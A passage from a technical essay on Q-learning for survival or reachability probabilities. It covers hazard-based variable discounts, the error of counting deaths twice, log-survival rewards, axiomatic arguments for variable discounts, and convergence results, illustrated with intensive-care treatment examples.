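Beside the ordinary Bellman optimality equation, the survival version has no reward on any intermediate step, a value of 1 at release, and 1 − h(s,a) in place of γ. The Q-learning update changes in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

In the earlier example, the patient with low blood pressure had an entry of 0.50 for giving fluids and a best entry of 0.80 an hour later. If the hazard for that hour is 0.02, the target is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784, and with α = 0.1 the entry for giving fluids rises to 0.528. An existing deep Q-learning program needs only a one-line change and a model that supplies the hazards.

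Reinforcement learning already had variable discounts. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount depend on the state, the action and the next state, and multiplied these discounts along the path to weight each later reward. An episode ends wherever the discount is 0, so White needed no separate rules for tasks that end and tasks that continue. *Transition Based Discount Factor for Model Free Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used such discounts in the Q-learning update. In White's notation, the simplest way to code survival is a discount of 0 for a step that actually ends in death and 1 for every other step. The average of that discount over the possible next states is 1 − h(s,a), which is Nanayakkara's discount.

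When 1 − h replaces γ, it matters whether the 1 is the value of the release state or a reward for entering it. It made no difference in the undiscounted problem, but Q-learning doesn't discount the reward on the current step. If a program gives the 1 as an ordinary reward on the step into release, the hazard of that step is left out, and the slow treatment gets a value of 0.918 instead of 0.9. The program should either treat the 1 as the value of the release state or multiply the reward by 1 − h as well. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) do the latter in a related method in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, multiplying both the reward and the discount by the same continuation probability.

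### Hazard and survival-conditioned transitions

The new equation may look like a new objective, but it has the same solution as the undiscounted problem with rewards of 1 and 0. The only change is in how one writes the transition probabilities. Taking action a in state s leads to an unsafe ending with probability h(s,a). With the remaining probability, 1 − h(s,a), it leads somewhere else, and the survival-conditioned transitions describe where:

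$$p_{\text{surv}}(s'|s,a) = \frac{p(s'|s,a)}{1 - h(s,a)} \qquad \text{for every } s' \text{ that is not an unsafe ending}$$

The undiscounted Bellman equation averages the next values over all next states. Unsafe endings have value 0, so their part of the sum disappears, and what remains is

$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') = h(s,a)\cdot 0 + \bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\sum_{s'} p_{\text{surv}}(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

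The right-hand side is the survival recursion. No policy gains or loses value from the rewriting.

Among patients who survive a day of the slow treatment, the probability of leaving is 0.18/0.98, or 0.184, and the probability of staying is 0.80/0.98, or 0.816. The recursion then gives

$$0.98 \times (0.184 \times 1 + 0.816 \times 0.9) = 0.9$$

which agrees with the value found earlier. For the fast treatment, all survivors leave, so the value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

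Survival-conditioned transitions are calculated given only that the patient survives the current step. To compare costs among successful runs, Kolobov and colleagues instead used transitions conditioned on the patient surviving the whole stay, which gave a daily chance of leaving of 0.20.

### Sampled deaths or estimated hazards

Since the objective is the same, the reason to use hazards must lie in estimation. The simpler alternative is to update the table from deaths as they occur, as Chang and Bansal (2026) do in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount. It fixes the values at 1 in target states and 0 in other terminal states, and moves each remaining entry towards the best value in the observed next state. Because that state comes from the true dynamics, the update target is correct on average, and the algorithm needs no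 model.

The difference between the two methods is visible in a single day of the slow treatment. Suppose the table already has the correct entry of 0.9. The last column of the table below shows what happens if a program mixes them.

| What happens that day | Probability | Target with sampled deaths | Target with hazard, survivors only | Target with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient leaves | 0.18 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
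| Patient stays | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Patient dies | 0.02 | 0 | not used | 0 |
| Average target | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.882 |

The first two methods have the same average target, but the target is much noisier when deaths are sampled. Its variance is then 0.018, and nine tenths of that comes from the 2 per cent of days on which the patient dies. Using a known hazard reduces the variance to 0.0014, about a twelfth as large. A learner that relies on sampling also has to wait longer to see a death when deaths are rarer. In Nanayakkara's intensive-care records, only 0.07 per cent of the hourly states were death states.

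However, one has to estimate the hazard from the same deaths. When the values are stored in a table and the set of records is fixed, the gain can vanish. Suppose 100 patients in the same state received the same action and 2 of them died. The natural estimate of the hazard is 0.02. Multiplying the survivors' average next value by 0.98 gives the average over all 100 patients with the deaths scored as 0, so the two methods produce the same result.

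A hazard model helps only if it adds information from other states or from outside the data. For example, a neural network can learn from deaths among patients with similar blood pressure and lactate, and a doctor can build in existing medical knowledge about a condition. The estimate for a rare state then rests on more than the two deaths observed in it. But any systematic error in the model also carries over to the values, and more Q-learning will not remove it.

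Small errors in the hazard matter because they compound over the stay. If the model estimates the slow treatment's daily hazard as 0.03 instead of 0.02, and everything else is correct, the treatment's value falls from 0.90 to 0.86. If the estimate is above 0.044, the fast treatment looks better. Over 100 hourly steps, a constant hazard of 0.001 gives a survival probability of 0.90 and a hazard of 0.002 gives 0.82, so an hourly error of 0.001 changes the survival probability by more than 8 percentage points.

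Nanayakkara named the dependence on an approximate hazard model as a limitation and suggested, among other remedies, a hybrid that uses hazards over a short horizon and a value from standard reinforcement learning beyond it. Hazard errors would then compound over fewer steps, but the values beyond the horizon would be survival probabilities only if the standard method was also undiscounted and used rewards of 1 and 0.

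### Counting the same death twice

The last column of the table multiplies by 1 − h and also scores sampled deaths as 0. This charges the patient for the same risk twice. The average target is then 0.882 even though the table starts with the correct value, and each round of updates lowers the entry further. It settles where

$$V = 0.98 \times (0.18 + 0.80V)$$

which gives V = 0.817 instead of 0.9. Nanayakkara's paper does not discuss this error, and the calculations here follow from applying the recursion to the example.

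The error can make the agent choose a worse action, because it can reverse the order of the actions' values as well as lower them. Suppose two drugs each take two days, and the first day is safe under both. With drug A, half of the patients turn out to tolerate the drug and face no risk on the second day, while the other half face a hazard of 0.4. With drug B, everyone faces a hazard of 0.19 on the second day. All survivors then go home. Drug A saves 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 of its patients and drug B saves 0.81, so B is slightly better. If the program counts each hazard twice, A's value becomes 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.68 and B's becomes 0.81² ≈ 0.656, so the agent chooses A.

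This happens because double counting squares the survival probability of each possible course before averaging. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which for drug A is 0.64 + 0.04. The extra 0.04 rewards the spread between the drug's good and bad courses, so an agent trained this way would favour gambles, which is a worrying error in medicine.

The sampling condition in Nanayakkara's convergence theorem can lead to this mistake. Theorem B.1, in the appendix, assumes experience "generated from the underlying patient distribution" and moves each entry towards 1 − h times the best next value. Real patients sometimes die, so the condition, read literally, includes transitions into death, which have a next value of 0. The update would then converge to a value that counts the risk of death twice, not to the survival probability. The theorem gives the intended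 result if all the next states come from patients who survived the step, but it does not state this restriction. The practical algorithm, as Nanayakkara describes it, also fits the network to 0 at death states. Anyone who implements the method should check how records that end in death enter the updates.

To avoid the error, a program can leave out transitions into death and multiply by 1 − h, or it can keep them, score them as 0 and use no discount, as Chang and Bansal do.

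Multiplying ordinary transitions by a continuation probability can still be correct. Milosevic and colleagues do this with a continuation probability that describes a stopping event, which they add to the model when a robot violates a limit and explicitly distinguish from physical failure. The ordinary transitions do not include the stopping event, so the multiplication does not count it twice.

### Turning the product into a sum

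Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but the probability of surviving a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of surviving each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the reward at each step is log(1 − h), where h is the probability of not surviving that step, the undiscounted return along a trajectory is the logarithm of the probability of surviving it, and no variable discount is necessary.

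In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) proposed this reward for artificial agents that have to stay alive, such as robots that must keep their batteries charged. Yoshida wanted to maximise the probability of being alive after every one of T steps, and considered most earlier survival rewards to be hand-made, with no guarantee of producing survival. In Yoshida's derivation, the logarithm of the survival probability equals the expected sum of the log rewards plus a gap that is never negative, so the expected sum is a lower bound on that logarithm. The gap measures how much the agent's typical trajectories differ from its trajectories given that it survives.

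The same bound follows directly from Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its curve bends downwards, so the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\bigl(1 - h(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_t \bigl(1 - h(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

The two sides are equal when every course has the same survival probability. Otherwise the left-hand side is lower, and maximising it may select a different policy. Drug A has an expected log survival of half of log 1 plus half of log 0.6, which is −0.255. A treatment that gives every kind of patient a survival probability of 0.775 has the same score. An agent with this objective would therefore prefer a drug that saves exactly 79 per cent of every kind of patient to drug A, which saves 80 per cent overall. Double counting causes the opposite error,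 because it makes the agent prefer drug A to any uniform treatment that saves less than 82.5 per cent.

The log objective's aversion to spread depends on what the state records, even though some people may find it fair because it gives extra weight to patients who do badly. If the chart doesn't show who tolerates drug A, the model gives every patient a hazard of 0.2, and the log objective treats the drug as equivalent to an 80 per cent chance of survival for everyone. If a new blood test reveals the difference after the first day, that figure falls to 77.5 per cent, although the deaths are the same. The expected product is 0.80 in both cases.

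If the state recorded enough detail, the survival probability could be 0 for some patients. Their reward would be the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, so any policy with a chance of reaching such a state would have a value of minus infinity. Yoshida avoided this by assuming that the survival probability is always above 0.

Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of nine squares. The agent's battery drained by 1 per cent per step, one object recharged it and another was poisonous. The survival probability for a step was highest at a charge of 60 per cent, fell on either side of that, and halved if the agent ate the poison. An agent that acted at random had a median survival of no more than 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer, kept its charge near 60 per cent and, in the median evaluation run, never ate the poison. The reward produced sensible survival behaviour, but Yoshida compared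 the agent only with random behaviour, so the test could not show whether it maximised the survival probability itself. The training also used a discount of 0.95 and ended each episode at death, neither of which is part of the bound.

*Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (2024) rejects the logarithm for this purpose. It enlarges the state and adds absorbing states that earn no reward, so that an ordinary sum of rewards equals the safety probability exactly. The survival recursion is also exact, and it needs no logarithm because it multiplies by one factor at each step.

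### An axiomatic case for variable discounts

So far the variable discount has been a convenient way to write one objective. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) argued for it more generally, based on what a rational agent's preferences should look like. The agent compares prospects (a starting state and a policy to follow from there) or lotteries over prospects. Pitis assumes that the agent's preferences do not depend on the time or on how it reached the current state, and adds seven axioms.

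The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. A strict preference never runs in both directions. If the agent does not prefer A to B or B to C, it does not prefer A to C. Mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. Finally, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse. The other three concern sequences of decisions:

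- If two policies produce the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them, whatever they would do in situations that never arise.
- The agent ranks plans for the future in the same way just before an action as just after it, while the resulting state is still uncertain (dynamic consistency).
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches the utility of following the first policy forever, as n grows (horizon continuity).

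From these axioms, Pitis derived a Bellman equation in which both the reward and the discount depend on the state and the action:

$$U(s,a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\left[U(s',\Pi)\right]$$

Here U(s,aΠ) is the utility of taking action a and then following policy Π. The agent ranks later policies by the left-hand side before the action and by the expected utility on the right after it. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings identical, even for lotteries, so the two utility scales can differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The shift between the scales is the reward R, and the ratio of their units is the discount Γ. The proof does not require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

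Pitis illustrated the point with an agent that walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff. The agent can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. The utilities Pitis assigned to the routes look reasonable and satisfy the axioms, but no constant discount can reproduce them all. With γ = 0.9, the implied rewards put two of the paths in the wrong order. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) later described the result as a normative argument for discounts that depend on state and action, because a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational.

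The safe-ending probability fits this framework if every run ends. Pitis proved that the preferences in any undiscounted episodic task satisfy all seven axioms, and this objective defines such a task. With ordinary transitions, where death is one of the possible next states, R = 0 and Γ = 1. With survival-conditioned transitions, R is still 0 but Γ is 1 − h. The same preferences can thus be described with either a constant or a variable discount. The axioms permit Nanayakkara's discount, but they don't require it or require survival to be the goal. An agent that maximises a discounted sum of blood-pressure rewards also satisfies them.

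Several planning researchers proposed ranking policies by survival first and cost second, but this violates the fourth axiom. Suppose A and B both save 90 per cent of patients but A is cheaper, and C saves only 80 per cent. Then A ranks above B, and B above C. But any lottery between A and C with even a tiny chance of C saves fewer than 90 per cent, so it ranks below B. Pitis's theorem therefore does not cover this ranking.

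Pitis also allows Γ to exceed 1, provided that the discounts shrink future rewards in the long run. *Temporal-Difference Learning with State-Action-Dependent Discounting* (Yeh, 2024) extends Q-learning to this case for economic models, where a negative real interest rate makes the discount larger than 1. The extension is not needed here, because the discount 1 − h is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

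Another of Pitis's theorems shows that the optimal policy can have the correct utility without a variable discount, since some reward function achieves this for any constant γ below 1. In the slow treatment with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.045 per day does so if release keeps its value of 1. But calculating that reward, 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.9, requires knowing the survival probability of 0.9 in advance. Policies other than the optimal one may also be ranked in the wrong order. Chang and Bansal cite a proof by Alur and colleagues that no reduction from reachability to discounted rewards preserves optimal policies. This does not contradict Pitis, because the proof concerns translations that must work without knowing the transition probabilities. The hazard discount avoids this limit by using part of that knowledge, the probability of an unsafe ending at each step.

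Horizon continuity is the axiom that can fail for a safe-ending probability. In the slow treatment, the chance that the patient is still in the unit after n days is 0.8ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so what the policy does in the distant future hardly matters. But if the delivery robot can park for any finite number of steps and then deliver its parcel with certainty, doing so has a safe-ending probability of 1 however long it parks, while parking forever has a probability of 0.

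## When the learning rule converges to the true probability

With a constant discount, Q-learning converges because each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. In survival Q-learning, that factor is 1 − h(s,a). Where the hazard is zero, the factor is 1 and the error may not shrink.

### A floor under the hazard

Nanayakkara deals with this by assuming that, outside the release states, the hazard never falls below some positive number h_min. The update is then a contraction, by nearly the same proof as for a constant discount. Let T now apply the survival Bellman equation, and take two tables, Q and Q′. At release states T writes a 1 in both tables, so the gap there is zero. At any other state,

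$$\left|TQ(s,a) - TQ'(s,a)\right| = \bigl(1-h(s,a)\bigr)\left|\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - \max_{a'}Q'(s',a')\right]\right| \le (1-h_{\min})\,\lVert Q-Q'\rVert$$

by the earlier argument about maxima. Banach's theorem then gives exactly one solution. The same proof works for a fixed policy, with the policy's own next action in place of the best one.

This single solution is the safe-ending probability. Because the hazard is never below h_min, the chance that a run is still going after n steps is at most (1 − h_min)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Endless runs therefore have probability zero, and the expected product of continuation probabilities equals the probability of a safe ending.

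The guarantee is weak in practice because hourly hazards in intensive care are small. If every state had a hazard of 0.0007, the share of death states in Nanayakkara's records, the theorem would guarantee only that each sweep through the table multiplies the error by at most 0.9993. Halving the error could take about 1,000 sweeps, and reducing it to one per cent of its initial size about 6,600. To ensure that every entry is within 0.01 of its true value, a program would have to continue until no entry changed by more than 0.000007. The actual guarantee is even weaker, because 0.0007 is an average over the recorded hours and the theorem uses the minimum hazard, which is lower.

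Convergence is usually faster than the theorem guarantees, because the proof uses only the chance of death, while releases also end the process. The slow treatment from the earlier example has a daily hazard of 0.02, so the theorem guarantees that each sweep multiplies the error by at most 0.98, which halves it in about 34 sweeps. The actual factor is 0.80, the chance that the patient is still in the unit the next day, so the error halves in about three sweeps.

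The assumption fails if even one state-action pair has h = 0, because the hazard then has no positive lower bound. For example, a patient who has recovered and is only waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward has practically no chance of dying in the next hour. A neural network that estimates the hazard may obscure this problem, since it usually outputs a probability strictly between 0 and 1. But if its smallest estimate is one in a million, the guaranteed halving time is almost 700,000 sweeps.

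### Many solutions, of which the least is true

A small example from Xuan and Wang shows what can go wrong without the floor. An agent in a certain state has two actions. One keeps it where it is, and the other is an even gamble between the target and a failure. In medical terms, a doctor can wait, which carries no risk and changes nothing, or operate, after which the patient is equally likely to leave alive or to die. The best safe-ending probability is 1/2. The Bellman equation gives

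$$Q(\text{operate}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = \max\{Q(\text{wait}),\, Q(\text{operate})\}$$

Any number from 1/2 upwards satisfies the equation for waiting, so a table can list the value of waiting as 0.9 just as well as 0.5.

The true probability is always the least solution without negative entries. To prove this, we start with a table that is zero everywhere except at release and apply the equation repeatedly. After n applications, each entry is the highest probability of a safe ending within a fixed number of steps. That number grows with n, so the entries rise towards the true probability. Any other solution without negative entries is at or above the starting table, and averaging and taking a maximum both preserve that order. Since applying the equation leaves a solution unchanged, this solution is at or above every table in the sequence, and therefore at or above the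 limit.

Waiting is the simplest case of an end component, a set of states and actions within which an agent can remain forever. Formally, no action in the set can lead outside it, and the agent can reach any state in the set from any other. Inside an end component, the equation only relates the states' values to one another and to the values of the exits. It therefore still holds if all the states' values are raised together above the value of the best exit.

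A greedy agent, which always takes an action with the highest entry in its table, can fail even when every entry is correct. Waiting has a value of exactly 1/2, the same as operating, because a doctor who waits today can still operate tomorrow. The agent may break this tie by waiting, and it then faces the same tie the next day. If it waits every time, it never reaches a safe ending, so its true success probability is 0.

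Planning researchers had described both problems by 2011. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, published that year by Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, considers the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If the only aim is to maximise the probability of a successful shutdown, an operator can insert and raise the control rods forever without penalty. Their planner starts with values that are too high, finds groups of states that its current best actions never leave, and corrects their values. To avoid endless loops, it then builds the policy backwards from the goal, giving each state a best action that has some chance of leading to a state with an action already assigned. In the example, operating is the only such action.

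### Overestimates that never come down

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can start from zeros and approach the least solution from below. A learner that works from samples cannot rely on this, because a lucky sample may push an entry above its true value. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, where temporal logic is a formal language for goals such as "eventually reach A". The counterexample uses a variable discount, which is below 1 when the agent receives a reward and 1 at every other step. Earlier researchers had used such discounts with ordinary Q-learning.

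In the counterexample, the agent can either loop back to its starting state or take a risk that succeeds with probability 0.1. Rewards continue after a success, so a success is worth 10 in total and the starting state is worth 1. Suppose the agent begins by taking the risk twice and succeeds both times, which raises the entry for the risky action to 1.45. The agent then takes the loop five times, and each update copies part of this inflated value into the loop's entry, which reaches 1.036. The loop's entry can never fall again, because its target is the larger of the two entries. With more experience the risky entry comes back down to 1, and the agent then prefers the loop forever.

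The same thing can happen in the example of the doctor who can wait or operate, if the program samples deaths and uses a step size of 1 on the first visit to each entry. Half the time the first operation succeeds, and the entry for operating becomes 1. The next update for waiting copies that 1. Later operations bring the entry for operating back to about 0.5, but the entry for waiting stays at 1.

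If the hazard were known, the target for operating would be 0.5 every time, which would remove this source of luck. Luck could still enter through the states that survivors reach. For example, a risk-free procedure might leave half of the patients ready to go home and the other half with a survival probability of 0.2, so its true value is 0.6. If several early patients do well, the procedure's entry rises above 0.6, and the entry for waiting copies the excess and keeps it. Nanayakkara's theorem on learning from samples lists conditions on the data and the step sizes but does not repeat the requirement of a lower bound on the hazard. It needs that requirement too, because this example can meet all the listed conditions and still end with wrong values.

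*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) allows a discount of exactly 1 in some states and relies on the standard Q-learning result for convergence, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. But an agent in Hammond and colleagues' example can meet this condition and still learn the wrong values. Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiments nevertheless converged to optimal policies, so the failure does not always occur.

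Hammond and colleagues fixed their method with a "patient update". The agent keeps a list of the states it has passed through and updates them only when it receives a reward or reaches a state whose value is 0. This prevents a state's value from rising because it was copied back to itself around a loop without rewards. They also trained a second value function with an ordinary discount, which is used to choose the quicker of two policies with the same probability of success.

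### Finding the states that cannot succeed

Xuan and Wang (2026) recover the exact probability by evaluating one policy at a time. They first learn a discounted value, of the same kind as the safe-arrival value, that is zero exactly in the states from which the policy cannot succeed. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount in a similar way for deterministic systems. The discount makes its equation a contraction, and the sign of the value still shows whether the system can reach the target, but the value is not a probability.

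The algorithm then goes through three more steps:

- It fixes the value at 0 in every state whose discounted estimate is below a small threshold.
- It learns the values of the remaining states without a discount. From each of these states the policy eventually reaches either the target or a state fixed at 0, so the equation has only one solution.
- It estimates the value of every action by sampling next states, and changes the policy in a state only if another action is strictly better.

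In the example with the operation, suppose the first policy is to wait. Its discounted value is 0, so the algorithm fixes the state's value at 0. Operating is worth 0.5, so the policy changes to operating. The state is then worth 0.5, and so is waiting one more day before operating. Because the two actions tie, the algorithm keeps the policy of operating and terminates. Without the rule about ties, it could switch back to waiting.

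Xuan and Wang proved that, with probability 1, the algorithm stops at an optimal policy after finitely many changes. The proof assumes that both learning stages converge and that the values of single actions are exact. When the action values are sampled, the algorithm changes the policy only for an improvement of at least δ. It then stops, with high probability, at a policy that no single change of action appears to improve by more than 2δ.

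The threshold is hard to choose because it must lie below the smallest positive discounted value, which is not known in advance. The paper's experiment used γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.001, so a state from which success is certain but 135 steps away would count as hopeless. Intensive-care stays with hourly steps are often that long, so they would need a γ much closer to 1, and the first stage would take longer to converge. If the threshold is too high, the equation still has a single solution, but some values come out too low, which errs on the side of caution.

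The experiment used a grid of 20 cells in which an agent had to visit one place and then another without falling into a trap. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to one side. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.780, but its discounted value is 0.017, which means that its successful runs take at least 75 steps on average. Another policy succeeds with probability 0.675 and has a discounted value of 0.404. An agent that maximised the discounted value would prefer this second policy, even though it fails in 32 per cent of runs and the best policy fails in 22 per cent. Xuan and Wang's algorithm reached the best policy after seven changes, and its value estimates along the way were never wrong by more than 0.018. The algorithm had access to a simulator that could produce a next state for any action in any state, and no hospital has such a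 simulator.

### Expected time to termination in place of a discount

Chang and Bansal instead rule out the problem by assumption, but their assumption is much weaker than a positive lower bound on the hazard. They require only that no end component contains a non-terminal state, so the process ends with probability 1 whatever the agent does.

The paper's algorithm is Quasar, the undiscounted Q-learning described earlier. All table entries outside the terminal states start at 0. In each episode, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best and sometimes a random one, updating the table after every step until it reaches a terminal state. Training stops when no entry has changed by more than a chosen amount. The table needs one entry for each state-action pair, while a method that estimates transition probabilities needs one for each combination of state, action and next state.

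Without a discount the largest error need not shrink in every sweep. Chang and Bansal therefore measure errors on a different scale. Let L(s) be the longest expected time to termination from state s that any policy can produce. They divide the error in each state by L(s):

$$\lVert Q \rVert_w = \max_{s,a} \frac{|Q(s,a)|}{L(s)}$$

An error in a state far from any ending thus counts for less than an equal error close to one. One step uses up one unit of the expected time, so for every action a,

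$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,L(s') \le L(s) - 1$$

where L is 0 in terminal states. If the weighted error before an update is d, the ordinary error in each next state s′ is at most d × L(s′). After the update, the error in s is at most the average of these, which is no more than d × (L(s) − 1). Dividing by L(s) gives a weighted error of at most d × (1 − 1/L(s)). The table as a whole contracts by the factor

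$$\beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\max_s L(s)}$$

The slow treatment keeps a patient in the unit for five days on average, which gives β = 0.8, exactly the rate at which its error shrinks. If the hazard is always at least h_min, no expected time exceeds 1/h_min, so β is at most 1 − h_min. Nanayakkara's assumption is therefore a special case of the weaker one, which also suits intensive care better because some states there carry almost no risk, but no treatment keeps a patient in the unit forever.

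Since Quasar uses only one sampled next state per update, each update is an exact update plus a random error that averages to zero. With the usual step sizes and enough exploration, these errors cancel out and the values converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Greedy policies also become optimal after a finite time, because a greedy agent can no longer go round a loop forever.

Chang and Bansal distinguish their result from the theory of stochastic shortest paths, which requires that some policy reach the goal with certainty. Their result is closer to that theory than they suggest. If one treats every ending, safe or unsafe, as the end of the path and gives a reward of 1 for a safe one, every policy reaches the end with certainty, so the classical results for problems in which all policies terminate apply.

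If a process has end components, one must first merge each of them into a single state whose only actions are the exits. In the example, this removes waiting and leaves the operation as the only action. But to find the end components, one has to know which transitions are possible. A learner that has tried an action a thousand times without leaving a region can't be sure that the next attempt won't lead out. In Chang and Bansal's experiments, three of the nine test problems contained end components, which they merged before training.

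The nine problems come from a standard collection in verification research. Chang and Bansal ran two versions of Quasar. The online version updates its table during the episode, while the replay version stores the episode and makes the same updates afterwards, from the last step back to the first. They compared both with the method from *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), which learns a model by estimating the transition probabilities and computes a lower and an upper bound on the value. Each method had up to 36 hours per problem. The results table gives each method's final error in the value of the initial state. For the method that learns a model, the estimate is the midpoint of the two bounds.

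| Problem | Steps to target | True value | Error, online Quasar | Error, replay Quasar | Error, Palasamudram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.00013 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.007 |
| philosophers.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.000015 | 0 | 0.020 |
| rabin.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.000017 | 0 | 0.007 |
| ij.10 | 9 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.11 |
| consensus.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.79 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.039 |
| firewire | 76 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.12 |
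| pacman | 7 | 0.551 | 0.00016 | 0.00001 | 0.062 |
| zeroconf | 17 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.065 |
| csma | 47 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.041 |

The online version converges with probability 1, but the proof doesn't bound how long this takes, and the method fails on several of the deeper problems. On firewire its estimate was still 0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the target. The cause is the step size, which is one divided by the number of visits. This makes each entry the average of all the values ever used to update it, including the early zeros, and a correct value has to pass back through a chain of these averages. In a corridor with only one path, the entry at the start needs about 9,000 episodes to pass one half if the target is ten steps away, and more than 10³² if it is 76 steps away.

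The replay version passes the value from the target back to the start within a single episode, and it had the smallest or joint smallest error on every problem. On the six problems with a true value of 1, its error fell below 0.01 within 215 samples. These six are a weak test, because a program that guessed 1 after its first success would also have been right. Of the other three, only pacman and csma show that the algorithm can learn a probability well away from 0 and 1, and csma took ten million samples.

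On zeroconf, the true value is 0.00002 and the final error of both versions is also 0.00002, which is the error of a table that still contains its initial zero. The algorithm counted as accurate to within 0.01 after one sample, before it could have learned anything. Even the best policy succeeds only about once in 50,000 attempts, so a learner may see no success for a very long time. The bounds from Palasamudram and colleagues' method give a midpoint that is off by 0.065, but their upper bound of up to about 0.13 at least shows that the value is still uncertain. Similarly, a model that predicts no deaths at all is within 0.001 of an hourly hazard of 0.0007, so one has to check estimates of rare events against observed frequencies.

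### What a learner cannot know in advance

It would be simpler to translate the objective into ordinary discounted rewards and use an algorithm with established guarantees. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied when this is possible. The translation may use only the states, the actions and the goal, and every policy that is optimal for the rewards must also be optimal for the goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. They proved that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, even if the translation may also modify the process. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, the framework also excludes translations that preserve only the optimum.

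The fast and slow treatments show why. Suppose the designer has fixed every reward and a discount γ below 1. As the slow treatment gets slower, so that nearly every day leaves the patient unchanged, its discounted value approaches the reward for an unchanged day divided by 1 − γ, whether it eventually saves 90 per cent of patients or 10. A slow treatment that saves 90 per cent should rank above a fast one that saves 50 per cent, and a slow one that saves 10 per cent should rank below it. Both rankings can hold however slow the treatment is only if the fast treatment's value equals that limit. The same reasoning applies to a fast treatment that saves 60 per cent, so its value must equal the limit too. The translation therefore fails, because it makes the agent indifferent between saving 50 and 60 per cent of patients.

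Alur and colleagues' result does not apply to Nanayakkara's discount, because the discount changes with the transition probabilities, which a translation in their sense is not allowed to do. If the slow treatment works ten times more slowly, the discount rises from 0.98 to 0.998 and the value stays at 0.9. However, the learner has to estimate the hazards. The alternative coding, with a discount of 0 on steps that end in death and 1 on all others, needs no estimates but does not guarantee a contraction.

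A related limit applies to guarantees after a finite number of samples. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a bound on how often they will propose a poor policy, calculated in advance from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have such a bound for reachability. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that such guarantees exist for a temporal logic goal if and only if the goal has a finite horizon.

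The obstacle is a rare transition whose effect builds up over time. Suppose an agent can either take a gamble that succeeds half the time or wait, and each step of waiting has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading out of the state. Waiting forever succeeds with probability 1 if the exit leads to the target and with probability 0 if it leads to a failure. A learner limited to a million samples will almost certainly never see the exit. For any number of samples fixed in advance, some process has an exit too rare for that many samples to reveal reliably. A constant discount removes the difficulty because events that far in the future then add almost nothing to the value.

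A learner that knows the smallest transition probability in the process can rule out rarer exits, which makes finite guarantees possible. Palasamudram and colleagues' method guesses this number. In stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples for an accuracy of 1/2ᵏ with a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the required accuracy is finer than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage onward, every policy the method proposes is therefore exactly optimal. But nobody can tell when that stage has been reached, because it depends on the same unknown probabilities.

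For intensive care, the practical solution is to limit the time considered. A known minimum hazard, h_min, provides a limit, because a stay then lasts more than n hours with probability at most (1 − h_min)ⁿ. With a minimum of 0.0007, however, that probability falls to 1 per cent only after about 6,600 hours, or nine months. If a hospital counts survival only over the first 90 days, the problem has 2,160 hourly steps, and finite guarantees exist without any assumption about the hazard.

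## Survival Q-learning on intensive-care records

These guarantees apply only to tables of values. In intensive-care records, a patient's state consists of dozens of measurements and hardly any two hours are identical, so Nanayakkara used a neural network instead of a table and tried the method on records of patients with sepsis.

### The procedure

The method adds a hazard model to an ordinary deep Q-learning program:

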